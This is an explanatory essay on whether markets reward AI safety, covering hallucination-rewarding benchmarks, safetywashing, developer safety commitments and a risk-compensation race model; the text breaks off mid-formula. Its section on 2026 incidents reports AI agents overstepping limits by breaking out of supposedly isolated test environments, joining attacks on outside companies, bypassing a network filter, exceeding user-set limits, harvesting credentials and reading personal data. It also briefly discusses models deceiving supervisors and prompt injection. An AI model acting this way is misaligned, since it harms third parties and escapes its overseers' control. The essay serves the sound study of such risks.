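Buyers who distrust their own impressions can compare published test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that those scores can also favour the less reliable model. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model makes with confidence. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

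OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 2.7 points on average and give about 997 false birthdays. A model that always answers "I don't know" would score zero and rank below the model that guesses.

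A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

**p − L × (1 − p)**

The expected score of a guess is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when the chance of being right, p, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right if the penalty is one point, and more than 75 percent if it is three points. On the birthday question, a one-point penalty lowers the expected score of a guess to about −0.99.

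Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model is slightly more accurate by this measure, though it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting one twentieth of a point for each error would rank the newer model higher.

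Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench marks answers out of ten, with a suggested 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors. A model could therefore still score higher by making something up than by admitting uncertainty.

They also measured what happens when a developer tries to fix the problem. In their method, a model answers each question twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. The table gives the results for 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The article reports accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus that score.

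| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. Many customers would welcome that trade, but all four models look worse with it to a buyer who sees only their accuracy. The method also takes more computation, because the model has to write two answers and then compare them.

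Kalai and colleagues propose to state the penalty in the question itself, so that the model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when errors are costly. When they did this, the method improved the scores of all four models, even with no penalty for errors. (In that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.)

Their argument depends on how much headline scores influence buyers and developers. The review shows that the best-known tests mostly score accuracy, but a bank choosing a model can run its own trials and count the errors that matter to it. Kalai and colleagues also report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so the incentive to guess may have slowed progress but has not prevented it.

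### Safetywashing

A buyer might look instead at safety benchmarks, which are tests meant to measure whether a model is honest, fair or hard to misuse. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many of these tests measure something other than general ability. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their term for passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

Their method has three steps:

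1. They collected the scores of a few dozen language models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined those scores into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the single scale on which the models differ most. For chat models, this scale accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the same order, and zero would mean no relation.

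Scores on MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues classed as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the correlation was 62.1 percent. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these two alignment tests were about as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests were. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. A developer could therefore improve its alignment scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

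Chatbot Arena is the more revealing of the two because its votes directly record what users prefer. In 2024, users mostly preferred more capable models. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable system is less likely to cause an accident through incompetence, but a malicious user can do more damage with it. A buyer who picks the model with the highest score may therefore reduce the risk of accidents while increasing the potential harm from misuse.

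The study included models as small as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and its exact correlations may no longer hold for current models. A high correlation means that a property has tended to improve along with capability, so a good score is weak evidence of the developer's safety work, though the property may still be important. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. The hallucination results above suggest that some kinds of reliability vary separately from knowledge. Without the double-checking method, Claude Opus 4.5 gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5 but also fewer wrong ones, although Kalai and colleagues did not design that test as a controlled comparison between models.

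### Rare failures, outsiders and internal models

Even with better benchmarks, buyers would miss some dangers. Suppose one model causes a severe failure once in ten million tasks, and a rival's model does so once in a million. A business that runs 50,000 tasks a year has a 0.5 percent chance of seeing such a failure from the safer model and about a 5 percent chance from the more dangerous one, so most such customers of the more dangerous model would have no reason to switch. The developer could notice the higher failure rate much sooner because it sees all its customers' records.

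Better information also doesn't fix externalities, as in case C. A perfectly informed buyer would still have little reason to pay for a safeguard that keeps a model from helping a stranger on another continent plan a biological attack. If the safeguard also blocked some legitimate biology questions, the buyer might even choose a product without it.

Customers have the least influence over models they never use. A developer can use a model internally for months to write software or do research before releasing it, or never release it at all. Anthropic's "helpful-only" test models are one example. In the GPT-4o episode, the people who took part in trials, gave ratings and complained were all using ChatGPT. Only employees can notice an internal model's faults. They have good reason to report a model that damages the company's own work, but outsiders who would be harmed if the model were stolen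 or escaped have no way to object beforehand.

Developers do take some precautions that customers cannot see. OpenAI described checking potential frontier models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before release. Few customers would ever encounter these harms or notice if the tests stopped, so demand for a better product probably doesn't explain them. Regulation, reputation and the convictions of staff are more plausible explanations. In April 2025, OpenAI had formal tests for these harms but none for a fault that many users encountered within days.

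### The case that commercial safety carries over

It is reasonable to expect more from the market, and security is the best example. A defence against prompt injection works the same way whether the attacker wants to steal a company's invoices or use its AI system to attack a power station. If customers pay for the defence to protect their invoices, the people who depend on the power station are safer too. However, the defence protects only against hijacking, so it doesn't help when the customer is the attacker.

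Reliability might carry over in a similar way. A model that tells a programmer when it could not solve a problem may also be more honest about a mistake with much larger consequences, and people supervising powerful AI systems will depend on such honesty. But training on ordinary tasks may not work in unusual ones. Ren and colleagues describe the worry about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended does not. A model could then be honest in every task customers have given it and still deceive its supervisors in a situation that its training never covered.

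Revenue also gives a developer something to lose. If a company worth $500 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would destroy it, its expected loss is $500 million a year, and its owners should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the danger. The amount rises with the company's value, so a prosperous developer has a stronger motive for caution than a failing one. But if the same disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, preventing it would be worth up to $10 billion a year, and the owners would have reason to spend only 5 percent of that. They may have even less reason if they expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

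OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update supports the optimistic view for faults that users notice quickly and a developer can reverse. OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. Doing so would not have undone the harm if someone had already used the model to make a weapon, or recovered the model if a thief had copied it.

### Evidence that could decide between the two views

The most direct test would compare models of similar capability that differ in the qualities customers pay for, such as honest coding and resistance to prompt injection. Capability has to be similar for the reason Ren and colleagues gave. Researchers would give the models tasks unlike anything in their training, in which they could conceal a serious error, get around a security control or help with a dangerous request. If the commercially better models also did better on these tasks, the safety customers pay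 for would be carrying over to more serious risks. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training two copies of the same model, one with the commercial safety work and one without, and giving both these tasks.

Internal company records would help show why developers protect their models. If they protect internal models as carefully as the ones they sell, fear of disaster explains some protection that customer pressure cannot. If they add protection only shortly before release, customers and regulators probably explain more of it. OpenAI has promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when users like the model. A published list of the launches it had delayed for that reason, with the user trial results, would similarly show whether the company now acts against its own commercial signals.

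Changing the tests would show how much of the problem is poor information. If the main leaderboards began to penalise wrong answers and developers quickly adopted methods that reduce them, then buyers had wanted reliability but could not see it. Evaluators could run the same experiment for dangerous assistance by publishing comparable scores for how much each model helps an attacker. If those scores left sales unchanged, better information would not be enough, and developers would need another reason to pay for safeguards against it.

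## Which costly measures have developers adopted alone, and which have they dropped?

Developers have sometimes paid for safety measures that neither customers nor any specific law required. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have accepted delays and running costs to deal with particular dangers, but have dropped or weakened broad promises about what they would do later.

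### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The promise covered four years, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. To keep it, OpenAI would have had to give up products and experiments that it could otherwise have run on the same chips. Because the promised amount was fixed, it would have taken up a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If OpenAI had doubled its computing power every year, that share would have fallen from 20 percent in 2023 to 2.5 percent in 2026.

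The research team apparently never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, who wrote the analysis of alignment taxes, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised share. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and outsiders had no figures to check whether OpenAI kept it.

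Anthropic has since published an estimate that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026 went to safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Gan points out that this figure relies on best-effort labels. It also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all computing power, not just the part used for research.

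Anthropic has not said how much money this represents, but its accounts allow a rough guess. Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that were research, safety's share would be a little over 4 percent of total computing spending. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in those six months, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), so safety research would have cost about $390 million.

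A developer can take computing power for extra safety work from its customers, who then get less service, or from research on more capable models, which then arrive later. Gan models a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting the service that customers lose. Slowing research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will eventually free up. In Gan's baseline calculation, research becomes the better source once it uses more than 64 percent of computing power. Anthropic may be above that level, so Gan suggests that it should make room for extra safety work by slowing its capability research. This result depends heavily on assumptions, especially how much customers value additional service. Anthropic appears to prefer otherwise, since it keeps computing power in research while customers want more than it can supply.

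### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit exception for competition to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

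A sensible argument for this exception is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but may still drive away customers. However, the last condition still allows a large cut in safeguards. If OpenAI blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and a new competitor blocked 60 percent, OpenAI could drop to 65 percent and remain more protective. If every developer had the same exception, the least careful one could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards.

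Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally had no such exception. The company published it in September 2023 and promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous until it had sufficient safeguards. Other leading developers then published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Anthropic had already changed a smaller promise by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the 2023 version committed Anthropic to defining level 4 before it built a level 3 model. Opus 4 was its first model with level 3 protections. Obsolete found that the policy then in force described the dangerous abilities that would call for level 4, but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision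 from October 2024. Anthropic had listed the change in a comparison document on its website but not in the policy's main history.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company replaced the promise with safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases. It now presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

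Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company pausing while the others continued would not make the world safer. That is plausible if the company that takes the lead is less careful and the pause doesn't influence anyone. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that its good practices spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both claims can be true, because a competitor gives up much less by copying a testing policy than by copying a pause.

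Anthropic also had far more to lose by 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the company's value at around $4 billion when it made the promise. By the month it dropped the promise, it was worth $380 billion. A pause that cost 1 percent of the company's value would have cost about $40 million at the earlier valuation and $3.8 billion at the later one.

Anthropic's current policy still allows a pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the safeguards are adequate, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. If they want to go ahead mainly because other companies' systems pose the same risks, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve the risk report. Sharma asks what would happen if these people disagreed, and who would make sure that management obtained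 the approvals before proceeding.

### The cost of blocking weapons misuse

Anthropic introduced level 3 protections with Opus 4 after its testers found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. No American law required them. The main technical safeguard is classifiers that look for requests and answers about such weapons. The classifiers inconvenience customers when they block legitimate questions, and Anthropic pays for the extra computing. OpenAI applied its strongest biological safeguards two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent.

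Anthropic reported the costs of the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and those of its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

| Cost of the classifiers | 2025 version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Additional refusals in ordinary use | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Among a million ordinary requests, wrongful refusals would fall from about 3,800 to 500. The saving in computing is even larger. If Leike was right that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, only the first version was risky to adopt alone. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they depend on what its customers asked. Someone who works in biology would get more refusals than the average customer.

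Even with cheaper filters, a developer loses revenue when it acts against the customers it catches. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, The Indian Express reports. Its revenue in that period was about $33 billion, so these customers paid it between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of them broke commercial terms and posed no danger. Anthropic still earns money from rule-breaking customers while it investigates them, and it expects better enforcement to reduce this income.

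### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using hacking exercises to test its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. During the tests, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the exercise was scored.

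The first company harmed had no part in the test, but OpenAI soon had setbacks too. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3.

OpenAI paused again later that month. On September 20, an agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI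 gave no end date but said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision protected OpenAI's business as well as outsiders, since few companies would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the delay gave competitors an opening. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and in late October Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

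In similar incidents, four Anthropic models entered other organisations' systems during security exercises that lasted 10 to 34 hours, The Indian Express reports. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the instructions prohibited using it. In one case, an early model obtained administrator access, collected passwords and other credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had deliberately avoided oversight or worked together. It suspended some security tests and its riskier training exercises. The training pause lasted several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

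### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic took a more expensive step that autumn by delaying the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also called for legislation to slow the industry. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work was not good enough by January.

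Anthropic is using the time to move dozens of engineers from capability research to safety, security and compliance teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make them harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller experiments continue, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

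Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, although safety work may continue during that time. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Competitors did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. By a crude calculation, if growth at that rate arrived six weeks late, revenue would be about 16 percent lower than otherwise, a loss of more than $2.5 billion in a quarter of that size. The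 real loss is probably smaller because existing models keep selling and growth doesn't depend only on new ones. It could be larger if customers left and did not return.

Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would have started in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the delay, and will itself decide when the work is finished. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26 in the filing for its stock market listing, which gave protection against theft as the reason and did not yet mention alignment. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

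Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it made headlines, though index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. The company also had new products to sell during the delay, because it had released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, shortly before its shares began trading.

An earlier decision by Anthropic may have been a bigger sacrifice. Amodei says that the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it began this delay, so it was still willing to hold back a valuable model but no longer willing to commit to doing so in advance.

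### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A draft that Wang and Soni saw in September described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. The company must divide its money among safety, computing power and expensive researchers. It also told investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and that frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Delaying a release therefore interferes with the main way Anthropic expects to grow.

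The company still expects that "the market will reward" safety in the end. That is more plausible for reliability and security than for delaying pretraining.

Anthropic also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safeguards, NDTV Profit reports. A serious incident at any of them could cause a public backlash and heavy regulation of the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic can therefore pay for its own precautions and still suffer from a competitor's accident, which gives it a commercial reason to want rules that bind all developers.

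Anthropic could afford to delay a launch by 90 days. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of such a delay before they approve a launch. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic would spend about $4.5 billion on computing in 90 days, and in June it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers would also keep paying for existing models during the delay. But Anthropic's later commitments are much larger. They include at least $269 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it owes whether or not it uses all the computing power it has booked. If a delay led to a lasting loss of customers, Anthropic could have too little revenue to meet these commitments.

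Shareholders would find it hard to force either more caution or less. The seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Sharma writes that to enforce the trust's rules in court, an outside investor would need to hold, alone or with others, at least 10 percent of a particular class of votes for a year before the case and throughout it. The trust and the founders have their own rights to enforce the rules.

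### How unevenly developers adopt safety measures

Most developers have published less about costly precautions than these two. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compares developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety policies and openness, and asked eight outside experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received a D or a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

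The grades show a large gap between the leading three and the rest, but they are a rough measure of what companies do. The experts worked from public documents and questionnaires that companies could decline to answer, so a careful but secretive developer would get a poor grade. A company could also earn a good grade with a policy it later changed. When the institute collected its evidence, Anthropic's policy still contained the promise to pause. The institute also has strong views on the subject, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

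### Explaining the decisions

The order of events helps to separate the possible motives.

| When | Decision | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its superintelligence alignment team | The team's two leaders had resigned |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause and starts holding back Mythos | It raised $30 billion that month |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic report pauses in some training | Both companies' models had broken into outside systems |
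| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had escaped controls, and the new model had failed internal tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay | It had listed its shares 11 days earlier, and reported no incident behind the delay |

Self-protection best explains the pauses of August and September. OpenAI had known for years that a model might escape its controls, but it stopped training only after its own agents embarrassed it and exposed it to investigation. It also needed to find the fault before the same thing happened again. Anthropic's protection against theft is partly self-protection too, because its models are its most valuable property.

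Fear of regulation probably added to the pressure, though the dates do not show how much. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information only in October, after the first pauses, but companies can anticipate an inquiry. By November, Anthropic was asking for regulation, which makes its motive harder to judge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that such rules would let established developers shut out competitors who cannot afford as many lawyers. If he is right, a voluntary delay that strengthens the case for legislation could also help Anthropic commercially.

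Staff pressure has had mixed results. The resignations at OpenAI in 2024 did not get the company to keep its promise of computing power. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that employees have more influence before they join, when several companies want to hire them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had joined because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving forward.

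Of these cases, Mythos is the best evidence that a developer acted out of conviction. Anthropic gave up part of its lead for four months, before the summer's break-ins had frightened the industry. But it also had a commercial reason for caution, since a public release that led to serious attacks could have brought lawsuits and damaged its reputation. A clearer test of conviction would be an expensive delay by a company that was behind its rivals, had suffered no incident and expected no publicity. None of these cases meets all three conditions.

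## Why does competition discourage costly safety, and can better technology fix that?

Competition discourages safety measures that customers don't want, because a developer that adopts one alone can lose business to rivals. Better technology can reduce that loss by making safeguards cheaper. However, developers can also use safer technology to build more powerful systems than they would otherwise have risked building. In some models of competition, this cancels the whole benefit.

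Competition discourages only some kinds of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because this work is hard to separate from improving the product. But it argues that they neglect rare catastrophes. Research on those may serve a company's long-term interests, but a start-up has to raise its revenue now. Company leaders also seem to believe that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, amounts to deciding humanity's fate. Someone who believes that will accept a good deal of risk to avoid coming second.

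### The safety-performance tradeoff

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, companies compete to build a risky technology, and each level of safety allows a certain maximum performance. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earn more from it if no disaster happens. Modeling Cooperation, which built the interactive version with Trager, compares this to the stock market, where investors accept more risk for a higher expected profit.

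Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. If the companies kept performance the same, their systems would be safer. But each company could instead use the method to get more performance for the same amount of danger. Its rivals can do the same, so a company that uses the method only for safety will fall behind.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety advance has made each step less dangerous. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, the extra risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation argues that under competition, the extra risk can cancel the whole benefit. Weak regulation and externalities make the problem worse.

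*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. With risk compensation, the harm still falls on the same people, but any given action is less likely to cause it.

Some companies' safety policies have a similar effect by design. If a company has made a promise to pause like the one Anthropic dropped, better safeguards let it release a more dangerous model sooner. If the safeguards remove exactly as much danger as the more capable model adds, customers get a better product but the public is no safer.

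Risk compensation stops at the performance limit, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies already at the limit cannot turn a safety breakthrough into a more powerful system, so the breakthrough makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already building the most powerful systems they can. More cautious companies can still increase performance, and a small safety advance may encourage them to do so. Overall safety may not improve until the advance is large enough to bring them to the limit.

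### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the benefit can disappear. Two firms compete for one prize, and each chooses how powerful a system to build. One firm's performance is p and its rival's is q.

- The firm wins with probability p / (p + q), so a firm with twice its rival's performance wins two times out of three.
- It causes a disaster with probability kp, where k is the danger that each unit of performance adds. Better safety technology lowers k.
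- The prize survives only if neither firm causes a disaster.

If the prize is worth V, the firm's expected gain is

**V × p / (p + q) × (1 − kp) × (1 − kq)**

The firm cannot change the last term, which is the chance that its rival avoids a disaster. It therefore weighs its chance of winning against its own chance of disaster. Suppose the firms are level and one raises its performance by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by about half a percent, from 50 to roughly 50.25 in a hundred. Its chance of avoiding a disaster falls by about kp / (1 − kp) percent. The firm gains from more performance until the two effects are equal:

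**kp / (1 − kp) = 1/2, so kp = 1/3**

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster, whatever the value of k. If a breakthrough halves k, both firms double their performance and the risk stays at one in three.

Now suppose that no firm can build a system with performance above 100. The last row of the table also shows a technique that raises this limit.

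| Danger per unit of performance (k) | Performance limit | Performance chosen | Risk per firm | Chance that at least one firm causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 33 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.005 | 100 | 67 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.0025 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.00225 | 120 | 120 | 27% | 47% |

Halving k from 0.01 to 0.005 does not reduce the risk. Halving it again, to 0.0025, does, because both firms would choose a performance of 133 but cannot go above 100. If k starts at 0.01, researchers would have to make the technology three times as safe before the risk began to fall.

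The last row represents performance-enhancing safety. The technique makes each unit of performance 10 percent less dangerous, but it also raises the limit by 20 percent. Both firms go straight to the new limit, and the risk per firm rises from 25 to 27 percent. The technique would need to cut k by at least a sixth to keep the risk from rising. Improving performance can therefore make systems more dangerous, which is a problem for AE Studio's hope that companies will adopt alignment techniques because they improve performance. The numbers here are invented, so they can't show how often this happens in practice. The original model leaves out techniques that raise the limit. Modeling Cooperation expects them to cause some risk compensation, though probably less than when companies are far from the limit.

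The firms lose from their race as well. In the first two rows, each has a 22 percent chance of ending up with the prize. If both kept their performance very low, each would have a chance of almost 50 percent, so a rule that binds both could leave them better off.

### When safety research does lower the risk

The example's result is this stark partly because performance costs the firms nothing until they reach the limit. If each unit of performance cost a firm 0.1 percent of the prize, halving k from 0.01 to 0.005 would lower each firm's risk from about 28 to 25 percent. The firms would still build more powerful systems, but the cost would keep them from using up the whole safety gain.

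The example also assumes that the advance works equally well at every level of performance. Suppose instead that it halves the danger of systems with a performance of up to 40 and does nothing for more powerful ones. Both firms would then stop at 40, and each one's risk would fall from 33 to 20 percent. In this example, a method that stopped working at a known point would protect people better than one that worked at every level, because it would give both firms a reason to stop there. Modeling Cooperation likewise finds that safety advances that do not scale with performance can reduce risk, although safety researchers usually hope for methods that also work on much more powerful systems.

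The outcome also depends on what determines the winner. In the example, only the ratio between the firms' performances counts. If the size of the gap counted instead, and each unit of lead multiplied a firm's odds of winning by about 1.03, halving k from 0.01 to 0.005 would double each firm's risk from 33 to 67 percent, as long as no performance limit applied. Modeling Cooperation also found that a safety advance can raise the total risk, but only if it works at all levels of performance and the contest takes a particular form. It considers this highly unlikely in practice.

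Other changes affect the amount of risk without making safety research more effective. If danger grew with the square of performance, each firm would choose a risk of one in five, again whatever the value of k. If each firm also lost an amount equal to the prize in a disaster, each would choose a risk of one in seven. Starting from k = 0.01, researchers would then have to make the technology seven times as safe before the risk fell any further, compared with three times for the less cautious firms. Modeling Cooperation describes this pattern. The cautious firms are never more dangerous than the less cautious ones, but they gain less from a small advance because they have already given up performance for safety.

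Stafford and colleagues find something similar in their model of two states that must each decide whether to use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. Greater safety can at first increase the risk, because a state may respond by using a more dangerous version. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner because they were already willing to use the most dangerous versions.

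Giving the advance to only one firm can help in the original model, but it makes almost no difference in the worked example. If one firm's k falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and its rival's stays the same, the safer firm's risk drops to 28 percent, but the rival, having fallen behind, raises its own to 38 percent. The chance of at least one disaster falls from 55.6 to 55.4 percent.

### A race between three developers

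In the November working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster rival developers go than they would under a rule that bound them all. In Gan's model, three companies race through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company reserves 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to split the rest between developing more capable AI and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stood to gain.

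Two incentives push a company to go faster than developers would choose as a group. First, a company that arrives early is more likely to win commercial leadership. Second, there is an externality, because a company that causes a catastrophe also destroys its rivals' businesses but ignores their loss when deciding how fast to go.

Gan works out how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. The measure is the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the delay if it lowered this total by 0.25 percentage points, because a business that arrives a month later is worth about 0.25 percent less to them. A racing company demands a reduction of

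**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

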